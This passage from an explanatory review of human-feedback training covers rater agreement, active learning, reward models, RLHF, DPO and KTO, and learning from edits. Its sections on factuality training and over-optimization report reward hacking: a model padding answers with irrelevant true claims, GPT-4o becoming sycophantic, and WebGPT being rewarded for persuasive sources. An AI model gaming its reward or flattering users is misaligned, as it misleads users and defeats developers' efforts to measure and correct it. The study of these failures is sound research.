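| HelpSteer2, helpfulness scores | 0.47 | Initial ratings |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness scores | 0.71 | After removing untrusted raters and outliers |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 0.89 | After removing outliers and disputed pairs |

For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people compared each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three ratings closest to one another, and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than 2. If five people give −3, −2, 1, 1 and 2, the procedure keeps 1, 1 and 2 and records that the second answer is slightly better. It discards the ratings of the two people who clearly preferred the first answer, although the average of all five ratings slightly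 favors that answer. Wang and colleagues attribute the high kappa to strict recruitment and quality control as well as this filtering, but we can't tell from the kappa how much each of the three contributed.

Agreement also depends on the subject. In *TaP* (2025), human raters agreed on close to 80 percent of 300 pairs of answers. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 for 400 comparisons of dementia-care dialogues. In *AttuneBench* (2026), average agreement on emotional conversations was only 57.6 percent, with kappas from −0.02 to 0.23.

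### Carelessness and real differences of opinion

Raters preferred opposite answers in 39 percent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2's, leaving out cases where all the preferences were slight. Zhang and colleagues sorted a sample of these disagreements from each dataset by cause, and some disagreements had several causes. Length contributed to 38 percent of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44 percent in the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, raters disagreed over whether a 356-word answer to a question about gold and silver necklaces was better than a 53-word one. Unclear requests contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements in each sample. Errors in the answers contributed to 14 percent for MultiPref and 24 percent for HelpSteer2.

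A careless rater disagrees with other raters even on items with an obvious answer, and may change their choice when shown the same pair in a different order. A rater with unusual tastes is consistent, for instance by nearly always choosing the shorter answer. To tell the two apart, a developer needs many ratings from each person and several people's ratings of each item. Community Alignment, the data set described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), has both. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the median rater completed 26 conversations.

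Majority voting suits questions of fact better than questions of taste, where both verdicts are worth keeping. If three raters each pick the correct answer 80 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. But a majority vote records a 3–2 split over style as if it were unanimous. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 scores, which run from 1 to 5. It predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between two answers when raters agreed on the better one, and 1.34 when some raters strongly preferred one answer and some the other, so it had barely learned to distinguish a clear winner from a matter of taste. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead keeps the share of raters who preferred each answer, so a 3–2 split is recorded as 60 percent.

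### Quality control

Most projects start by restricting who can take part. Wang and colleagues required relevant degrees for science questions, work experience for programming questions and fluency for questions in other languages. Raters also had to justify each choice in one or two sentences. They could search the web to check facts but could not use language models. Other projects screen raters with a qualification test or a trial assignment.

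Developers can then mix in hidden items with known answers. Someone who guesses on ten yes-or-no items has about a 1 percent chance of getting at least nine right. But if nine of the ten responses being rated are accurate, a rater who always says "accurate" also scores nine, so the hidden items should include about as many bad responses as good ones. An expert should also be able to defend the known answers. If developers used hidden items about style, they would remove people for having a minority taste.

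Even careful people make poor judgments if they lack time or instructions. In 2025, AWU-CWA, a union for Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers. Of the 69 percent who had target times for their tasks, more than half said the target was often too short to do the work accurately. One former worker described having five minutes to read an essay, grade it and write feedback. Only 14 percent of respondents said it was completely clear what they had to do to stay in good standing, and another worker could not improve because nobody explained why work had been rejected. The two groups recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so dissatisfied workers may be overrepresented.

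Time limits probably harm judgments of accuracy most, because a rater can form an impression of style in seconds but may need half an hour to check a source. Raters may also lack the expertise to judge a response. According to the survey report, Google used to encourage raters to skip specialized content they could not judge, but since late 2024 has encouraged them to rate the parts they understand. A score for those parts is useful only if the form shows which parts the rater did not check.

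### Ratings written by AI

Some raters save time by using a chatbot to do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that multiple contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models were fired for this. One contractor said it happens "all the time", but nobody has published a count. The projects can include more than ten thousand people.

An internal document seen by Cox forbids reviewers to use AI detection tools, which it calls unreliable. Reviewers instead look for an overall pattern of signs, such as repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and very quick work. Quick work is weak evidence of AI use where employers also press raters for speed. One rater who worked on Google's models said managers even told raters to ask Gemini rather than spend an hour on research.

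When raters copy their ratings from a chatbot, the developer gets little that an LLM judge could not have supplied more cheaply, and the chatbot's errors enter data that the developer believes is human. Kappa will not reveal the copying and may even rise. *TaP* found that language models agreed with one another on more than 90 percent of pairs, more often than people did. A better check would look for raters who match a popular chatbot even on items where experts have found it wrong.

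Cox also spoke to a contractor for various AI companies who sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes deliberately chose the worst one. In the earlier example of three raters who are each right 80 percent of the time, replacing one with a random rater lowers the majority's accuracy from about 90 percent to 80 percent. Replacing one with a rater who always picks the worse answer lowers it to 64 percent, though hidden items would quickly reveal that rater.

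### Choosing which outputs to label

Even a careful rating adds little if the developer could have predicted it. Active learning therefore directs raters to the items whose labels are likely to improve the model most. This is like choosing a good clarifying question, but for a whole data set.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, built such a system at Google DeepMind. It works on 64 requests at a time:

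1. The language model writes 16 answers to each request.
2. One hundred small reward models, which share most of their network, each predict how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to another, for every possible pair.
3. For each request, the system selects the pair on which these predictions vary most.
4. A rater chooses the better answer in that pair.
5. The system updates the reward models and the language model, then moves on to the next 64 requests.

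Suppose four reward models each predict a 50 percent chance that a rater will prefer the first of two poems. Their predictions match, so another rating would do little to improve the models. For two explanations of a tax rule, the models put the chance that a rater will prefer the first at 10, 90, 10 and 90 percent. The average is again 50 percent, but at least two of the models must be badly wrong, and a rating would help show which.

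In one of the researchers' examples, the task is to say whether a comment is positive or negative. The least useful pair of answers is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most useful is "positive" and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the system matched a conventional method that used 200,000. The comparison overstates the effect of selection alone, because the conventional method collected all its ratings before training, while the new system kept updating its models. The rater was a simulation based on a larger Google model, so it had a single set of preferences and did not get tired. The paper's headline figure of a thousandfold saving is extrapolated to a million labels.

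### Uncertainty or a clear difference in quality

Training on the most uncertain pair of answers does not always work best. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each request and compared several ways of choosing two answers for an LLM judge to label. They used the labels both to fine-tune a model directly and to train a separate reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on tests scored from 0 to 1.

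| Pair selected | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Answers from a small and a large model, with no labels | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs of answers did worse than random choice for fine-tuning, and its small advantage for the reward model was within the noise. Choosing pairs with a large gap in quality worked well for both. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs gave better results than fine-tuning on 60,000 random ones. Melikidze and colleagues explain that a strong answer paired with a weak one gives a clearer training signal than two similar answers.

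The method in the last row needs no labels because it assumes that the larger model's answer is always better. For fine-tuning, it beat every method that used labels, though mostly because of one test of general preference. It was the worst of the four for training a reward model, where labels still mattered.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no saving when they repeatedly trained models on comparisons of the models' own latest answers. They selected the requests on which the model's output was most uncertain, then pairs of answers with a large predicted gap between them. This did no better than random choice and took about 20 times as long per round. However, random choice sometimes caused a small model, Gemma-2B, to lose much of its general ability, and selection prevented this. They suggest that a model's latest answers are already informative enough to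 make careful selection unnecessary, but they tested only one selection method, on models with up to 7 billion weights.

All three studies used automated raters instead of people. They show that selection can sometimes reduce the number of labels needed, but not how many hours of human work it would save.

### When uncertainty is only noise

Uncertainty can come from a lack of data or from people's real disagreement. More labels reduce the first kind but not the second. A system that selects items only by how uncertain they are may keep paying for ratings of the two poems, about which people will always disagree. *JUCAL* (2026) recommends estimating which kind of uncertainty dominates before collecting anything. If disagreement dominates, learning more about each item is more promising than adding labels. For a chatbot's answers, that could mean showing raters more of the user's conversation.

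The two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate in practice. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) tests selection on emotion labels, where people often disagree. BALD, a rule designed to find items whose uncertainty more data would reduce, collapsed, while random selection remained stable. By contrast, *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) found that the two kinds complement each other when selecting reasoning steps to label. These steps are usually either right or wrong, so taste probably had little influence on the labels.

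The measure of disagreement also matters. Two reward models that give an answer a 60 and a 90 percent chance of winning make predictions that are further apart than two that give it 40 and 60 percent, but only the second pair disagrees about the likely winner. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that selection works best when it targets disagreement about the most likely label, which would favor the second case.

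A developer can test for noise by having several people rate a small first batch. If the reward models disagree on an item but the raters do not, similar items are worth labeling. If the raters also disagree, the money is better spent on clearer criteria or on other items. Some of the budget should still go to randomly chosen outputs, because deliberately difficult cases cannot show how often the model is wrong in ordinary use.

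## Training on ratings and comparisons

Raters judge outputs that already exist. To improve the model's answers to new requests, developers have to use those judgments to change its weights. The classic procedure trains a reward model to predict people's judgments and then uses its scores for reinforcement learning. Later methods skip one of these steps.

### From comparisons to scores

A pairwise comparison shows which of two outputs someone preferred, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each output. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects the two. It assumes that every output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of someone preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

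**P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))**

If A scores 1.2 points more than B, e^(−1.2) is 0.30, so the probability is 1/1.30, or 77 percent. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of 3 points gives 95 percent. Adding 10 points to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

The formula combines everyone's preferences on one scale. If 77 of 100 people prefer a short answer to a long one, the short answer scores 1.2 points higher, whether the other 23 were careless or like long answers.

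### Fitting a reward model

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. Training then reduces this loss, in which log is the natural logarithm:

**loss = −log P(the output that the rater preferred)**

Suppose the reward model scores A 1.2 points higher than B, which implies a probability of 0.77 that the rater chooses A and 0.23 that the rater chooses B. The loss is −log 0.77 = 0.26 if the rater chose A and −log 0.23 = 1.47 if the rater chose B. In both cases, training raises the score of the chosen output and lowers the other, but the push on the scores is more than three times as strong when the rater chose B, because that choice had a low predicted probability. Mistaken ratings often have low predicted probabilities too, so they can have a large effect.

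*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large-scale example at OpenAI. Raters ranked four to nine outputs for each request, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they processed all the pairs from one request at once. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by raters whose data they had trained on, and 69.6 percent of those made by other raters. Raters agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, so there was little room for a reward model to do better.

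### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

The policy, the model in training, now writes outputs, and the reward model scores them. Training on the score alone would let the policy drift toward strange outputs that happen to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

**maximize E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)**

Here x is a request, y is an output from the policy π, and π₀ is the starting model, which has usually had some fine-tuning on example answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's outputs. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities to all outputs. If an output is 150 times as probable under π as under π₀, the log-ratio is 5.0. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.5, which reduces a score of 2 to 1.5.

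Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kinds of output on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents the policy from collapsing to a single high-scoring answer. They also show that the best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

**π*(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)**

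Suppose the starting model gives a cautious answer to some question 90 percent of the time and a confident one 10 percent of the time, and the reward model scores the confident answer 1 point higher.

| β | Cautious answer | Confident answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 11% |
| 1 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.1 | less than 0.1% | more than 99.9% |

With β at 10, the penalty is so strong that the raters' judgments have almost no effect. With β at 0.1, the model gives the confident answer almost every time. That is fine if the confident answer is better, but if the reward model has misjudged it, the model will almost always make an error that it used to make only occasionally.

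In practice, training approaches this ideal through many small updates. PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits the size of each update, was long the standard algorithm. The more recent GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the policy generate several outputs for each request and favors those that score above the group's average.

### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning is expensive and often unstable, partly because the policy has to keep writing new outputs during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs neither new outputs nor a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. If scores determine the best policy, then any policy also implies a set of scores:

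**r(x, y) = β × log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x**

Both outputs in a comparison answer the same request, so the last term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference. The loss then contains only the policy and the starting model:

**loss = −log σ(β × (log-ratio of preferred output − log-ratio of rejected output))**

σ(z) stands for 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the Bradley-Terry curve. Take one pair with β = 0.1:

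- The preferred output has a log-ratio of +2, so the policy makes it e² = 7.4 times as probable as the starting model did.
- The rejected output has a log-ratio of −1, so it is 0.37 times as probable as before.
- The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3.
- The implied probability that a person prefers the first output is σ(0.3) = 0.574.
- The loss is −log 0.574 = 0.555.

Before training, both log-ratios were 0, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.693, so the policy has made some progress on this pair. Further training raises the preferred output's probability and lowers the rejected one's, with the strongest updates coming from pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. In tests with models of up to 6 billion weights, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at summarizing and single-turn dialogue.

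The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so values of −1 and −4 would give the same 0.555, even though the preferred output has become less probable than it was before training. The lost probability goes to other outputs, which raters may never have seen. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists this fault, called likelihood displacement, among the known weaknesses of DPO.

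### Learning from single yes-or-no ratings

A thumbs-down on a single output has no partner to form a pair. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a method for such ratings and named it Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the psychologists who described how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. In KTO, the reference point z is an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the starting model overall. Each output has a value that training tries to increase:

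- **Good output:** σ(β × (log-ratio − z))
- **Bad output:** σ(β × (z − log-ratio))

With β = 0.1, z = 0.5 and a log-ratio of 2, the value is 0.537 if the user approved of the output and 0.463 if not. Training to increase this value makes the output more probable in the first case and less probable in the second. The reference point, z, discourages changes that make a good output more probable but also shift all the policy's other outputs, because such changes raise z too and cancel the gain.

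KTO does not need equal numbers of good and bad ratings. When there is one good output for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each good output 10 to 15 times as much weight as each bad one. With Llama-7B, KTO still outperformed DPO trained on all the pairs after they discarded up to 90 percent of the good examples. In another test, they trained with KTO on only one output per request, which cut the training data by 72 percent. An LLM judge preferred the KTO model's answers to the reference answers 63 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for DPO, a difference within the margin of error.

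KTO largely ignores examples that are very hard for the policy to fit. This protects it from mislabeled ratings, but KTO may also fail to learn from difficult ratings that are correct. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore advise using KTO for yes-or-no data and for contradictory comparisons, and DPO for comparisons with little noise. *MR-Align* (2025), a method for making reasoning models more factual, builds on KTO and describes it as robust to unequal numbers of good and bad labels.

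### Choosing the best of several outputs

A reward model can improve answers without changing the model that writes them. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n outputs for a request, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the top one. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 4 outputs is on average 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.8 above, and the best of 64 is 2.3 above. Each fourfold increase in n takes four times the computation and raises the top score by less than the one before.

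Using a reward model to select the best of several outputs can improve answers more than using it to retrain the model. In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), raters preferred the best of 64 answers, as scored by a reward model, to a single answer from the same model 68 percent of the time. When the model was instead trained by reinforcement learning on the same type of reward model, raters preferred its answers to the original model's 58 percent of the time. But selection can't help if all the outputs share the same error, and it requires extra computation for every request.

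| Method | Data it needs | Main cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | Thousands of comparisons or more, ideally with new ones during training | Several models running at once, and careful tuning | Large teams that want to combine several kinds of reward |
| DPO | A fixed set of consistent comparisons | One training run | Small teams with good comparison data |
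| KTO | Yes-or-no ratings, even if most are of one kind | One training run | Products that collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down |
| Best-of-n | A reward model, either new or existing | n outputs for every request | Few but important requests, or a model whose weights the developer cannot change |

A very small number of comparisons is not enough to train a new reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reward models of every size did hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same comparisons four times did not help, but collecting four times as many did.

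### InstructGPT and WebGPT

Two OpenAI projects established that training on comparisons works for language models. Both started from GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

To build InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers to about 13,000 requests, trained a reward model on rankings of answers to 33,000 requests, and ran reinforcement learning on another 31,000 requests. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

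InstructGPT also made up less information than GPT-3 on tasks such as summarizing a given text, doing so in 21 percent of cases compared with 41 percent. This difference reflects the combined effect of the example answers and the rankings. Raters put helpfulness to the user first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the reward model learned a slightly different standard from the one the researchers cared about most. Training also made the model worse on some standard language tests, which the researchers largely fixed by mixing in ordinary text prediction.

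Raters often can't tell whether an answer is true. WebGPT addressed this by searching the web through a text-only browser and quoting the pages it visited, so raters could compare each answer with its sources. Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and 21,500 comparisons of answers. Raters preferred the answers of the best model, which used best-of-64 selection, to those of the human demonstrators 56 percent of the time, and to the most popular answers on the forum Reddit 69 percent of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75 percent of the model's answers were true, but only 54 percent were both true and informative.

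The sources made checking easier, but Nakano and colleagues warn that the procedure also rewards a model for choosing sources that raters will find convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence. When someone asked whether a person who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, WebGPT replied that wishes can come true "by the power of thought".

### Training for factual accuracy

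Newer experiments reward models directly for accuracy, using software instead of human raters to check each claim against evidence. The software makes this training affordable, since human checking costs an estimated $4 per answer.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested several such rewards on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. For DPO, they had the model write ten answers to each question and paired a more accurate answer with a less accurate one of similar length. They also tried reinforcement learning with rewards based on three measures: the share of claims that the evidence supported, the number of supported claims ("detail"), and whether an LLM judge preferred the answer to the original model's ("relevance"). The table gives averages over six tests. The last column shows how often a stronger judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original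 model's.

| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| DPO on accuracy | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Reinforcement learning: accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Reinforcement learning: accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Reinforcement learning: accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Every method made the answers much more accurate, but the judge preferred the originals when training did not reward relevance. The most accurate and detailed model had the worst result in the last column. It had learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked in an early run who Leon Wildes is, the model answered that he is an immigration attorney, added that it had few details about his work, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Adding relevance to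 the reward for accuracy lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points and made the answers better than the originals overall.

In these experiments relevance fell but the number of supported claims did not. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, found that completeness can fall too. Their accuracy reward was all or nothing: an answer earned 1 point if it contained no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise. They measured completeness with a checklist of the points that a good answer to each question should cover. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, another small model:

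| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less of what the question required. Part of the improvement came from shorter answers, which fell from 16.0 to 11.7 sentences in the original model. If each sentence has the same independent chance of being unsupported, that reduction alone would raise the share of fully supported answers from 21 to about 32 percent, roughly half of the gain. In a second model, based on Llama, support rose from 20.6 to 51.2 percent while the number of factual sentences fell from 19.4 to 8.6. By the same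 rough estimate, shorter answers could account for most of that gain.

The combined reward produced a smaller improvement in support, but the answers became longer, so shorter answers cannot explain that improvement. The combined reward also helped on tasks unlike those in training. In creative writing, the original Qwen model beat a fixed competitor 20.8 percent of the time, the model trained only on support 10.8 percent, and the one trained on the combined reward 29.2 percent.

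The two studies probably differ on completeness because of how they scored accuracy. Under an all-or-nothing rule, every extra sentence could lower the score. Chen and colleagues divided the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one, so one supported claim on its own scores 0.5 and thirty score 0.97. This rewarded their model for adding claims, as long as they were easy to get right.

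*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also scores answers on both the truth of their claims and their coverage of relevant facts, but it builds its checklist from facts the original model has already learned. This avoids slow web searches and avoids pushing the model to state things it hasn't learned.

These experiments used small models, and software did all the judging. A developer who wants accurate answers should expect such training to work, but should measure relevance and completeness separately because either can fall while the accuracy score rises.

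### Over-optimization

Over-optimization is training a model on a stand-in for quality past the point where real quality stops improving. In one example, the scores of the rubric-trained medical models described earlier rose while their answers became less accurate and less relevant.

Measuring the effect precisely takes more human judgments than most projects can afford, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as true quality. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, from which the researchers trained smaller reward models. They then optimized outputs against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold one. The small model's scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed this curve:

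**R(d) = d × (a − b × d)**

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, numbers chosen only to show the shape, real quality changes as follows:

| Distance d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in real quality | 0 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0 |

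Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 outputs per request, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, d × (a − b × log d). Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised real quality.

The highest-scoring output is often one that the reward model has overrated. If the model's errors vary as much as true quality does, and both follow normal distributions, on average only half of any gain in the score reflects better quality. Such random errors can slow improvement but cannot reverse it. Quality falls only if the reward model also makes systematic errors, such as continuing to reward length after the extra text has stopped being useful. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists longer answers, agreement with the user and fabricated reasoning as typical ways in which the score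 and true quality diverge.

DPO also over-optimizes, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and related methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. Quality can begin to fall before training has completed one pass through the comparisons.

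How far it is safe to go depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in real quality from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K. Apart from constants, the limit is:

**gain ∝ √(min(log M, K))**

The gain is determined by the smaller of two quantities, K, the allowed divergence from the starting model, and log M, where M is the number of comparisons. When K is smaller, the developer is not using all the information in the data. When log M is smaller, moving further from the starting model brings no benefit and risks over-optimization. K should therefore grow with log M, increasing by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in comparisons.

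The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 41 percent. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again labeled by a large reward model, the square root of log M explained 99 percent of the variation in the best gain for the smallest reward model, compared with 57 percent for a straight line in M. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human raters or by retraining a model, and their theory covers only comparisons chosen in advance.

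### Fresh comparisons, several reward models and early stopping

Developers can avoid that last restriction by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. This gives them on-policy data, meaning feedback on outputs from the version of the model being trained. If the policy has started writing long introductions because the reward model scores them highly, raters will see those introductions and mark them down, and the next reward model will be trained on their judgments. Ouyang and colleagues describe repeating this cycle, though most of their comparisons came from the model before reinforcement learning. The Google DeepMind system described earlier also works this way.

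A lack of fresh data may have made WebGPT's reward model less reliable during reinforcement learning. The reward model had been trained mostly on outputs from the imitation-trained model and from best-of-n selection. Nakano and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason it was more robust to selection than to reinforcement learning, which produced outputs less like its training data.

Another defense is to train several reward models and trust a high score only when they agree. Suppose three models score one answer 2.8, 2.9 and 3.0, and another 1.0, 4.0 and 5.0. The second answer has the higher average, but a cautious developer would compare the lowest scores and choose the first. This works against errors that differ between the reward models, but if all three learned from raters who liked confident answers, they will all overrate confidence. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies of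 the method, one of which concludes in its title that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

The easiest defense is to stop training early. The developer saves copies of the policy during training, has people or an independent judge compare their outputs, and keeps the best copy. The developer cannot use the training reward model to decide when to stop, because its scores keep rising. A second reward model trained on separate comparisons is better but not fully reliable. WebGPT's second reward model predicted human preferences well for best-of-n selection, but the researchers did not extend that conclusion to reinforcement learning.

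In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It made training level off sooner but did not give better quality at the same distance from the starting model. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) makes a stronger case for the penalty. Training with it remained stable, while a method that did not use the starting model badly over-optimized one model with 2.8 billion weights. Models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion weights moved about as far without immediately collapsing, so a distance that is safe for one model may not be for another.

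### Human comparisons in current training

Comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. Developers turn to human preferences mainly for general requests whose answers no program can check.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained ChatGPT's models at that time. It first fine-tuned them on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then ran reinforcement learning with a weighted mix of many reward signals, which covered whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the company's written rules for model behavior, and whether users liked them. The weights matter as much as the signals, because adding a signal weakens the others. OpenAI believes this happened in the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, when a new reward based on users' ratings, together with other changes, reduced the influence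 of the main reward signal.

Contractors were still rating ChatGPT's replies in 2026, according to the leaked guides described earlier. Neither the guides nor OpenAI's 2025 account shows how much those ratings count compared with automatic checks and AI feedback.

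## Training on corrections, edits and written criticism

A rating shows how good an output is, but not which part made it good or bad. Suppose a chatbot drafts a 200-word email that names the wrong day for a meeting, and the user gives it a thumbs-down. Training on that rating makes the whole draft less probable, including the 199 words that were fine. The effects on those other words average out only over many rated drafts, some with the mistake and some without. If the user instead changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday", that single edit shows which word was wrong and what should replace it.

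Long tasks make the problem worse. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an announcement from the company behind the Cursor code editor, notes that a coding agent's work on one task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one failed action among hundreds barely affects the final score. If every attempt at a problem fails, the scores give no direction at all, because GRPO has no above-average output to favor. Written criticism can still explain what went wrong in each attempt.

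### Three ways to use an edit

People edit AI drafts because they need the finished text, so writing and coding assistants collect edits without paying anyone. For example, a user who asks for a reminder to a colleague might change the model's "Hey Sam, the report is late again" to "Dear Sam, the report is late". *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train on such edits.

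- **Example to imitate:** Fine-tuning makes the edited sentence more probable as a response to this request. The original draft plays no part.
- **Preferred half of a pair:** The edited sentence counts as better than the draft, and direct preference optimization (DPO) widens the gap between their probabilities. The model also learns to avoid "Hey" and "again".
- **Cost:** Edit distance counts the words that the user replaced, inserted or deleted. Here the user replaced one word and deleted another in a draft of seven, so the cost is 2/7, or 0.29. A second model learns to predict the cost of new drafts, and reinforcement learning makes expensive drafts less likely.

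The edit cost measures how much the user changed but not what they changed. It counts every word equally, so replacing "Tuesday" with "Thursday" adds as much as replacing "Hey" with "Dear". Correcting a serious factual error can therefore add less than rewriting a clumsy paragraph. If the user changes nothing, the cost is zero and the draft is an example to imitate, but there is no edited version to pair with it.

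### Thorough and partial edits

Misra and colleagues also compare the methods mathematically. Their result for imitation depends on how thoroughly people edit. Suppose that, whatever the draft, the user has a probability of at least γ of turning it into the ideal response. Then, under their assumptions:

**distance of edited outputs from ideal ≤ (1 − γ) × distance of drafts from ideal**

Distance here means the share of probability that would have to move between outputs to make one distribution match the other. If the drafts are 0.8 away from the ideal, the edited versions are at most 0.08 away when γ is 0.9, but may still be 0.72 away when γ is 0.1. A model that imitates the edits will be as far from the ideal as they are, and more data does not reduce that distance.

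Preference pairs avoid this limit because the edits only have to improve the draft. Misra and colleagues assume that people turn a worse output into a better one more often than the reverse, in proportion to how much more probable the better one is under the ideal policy. Under this assumption, training on enough pairs leads to the ideal policy even if users rarely make a draft as good as it could be. Training needs more pairs if the logs cover few of the outputs the trained model might produce. Learning from costs makes most sense when the other two methods work poorly, costs follow a simple pattern and the original model already writes good outputs fairly often.

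Since no method wins everywhere, Misra and colleagues tried two combinations. One adds the imitation and preference losses and trains a single model on the sum. The other trains several models and chooses among them during use. For each request, it picks the model with the lowest value of:

**average edit cost − α × √(log t / n)**

Here t is the number of requests so far, n is how many of them this model has answered, and α sets how much the system experiments. The subtracted term favors models with few tries, so that a few unlucky results do not rule them out. With α = 0.1 and 55 requests, a model with an average cost of 0.30 over 50 requests scores 0.27. A model with an average cost of 0.35 over 5 requests answers next because its score is lower, at 0.26.

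In the experiments, a language model with hidden preferences, such as "bullet points" or "brief", edited summaries and emails written by Llama-3.1-8B. The preferences depended on the type of source text. Thorough editors enforced every preference, while partial editors enforced a random few. The table shows the average edit cost on 200 new requests, always with a thorough editor.

| Method | Summaries, thorough edits in training | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
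|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
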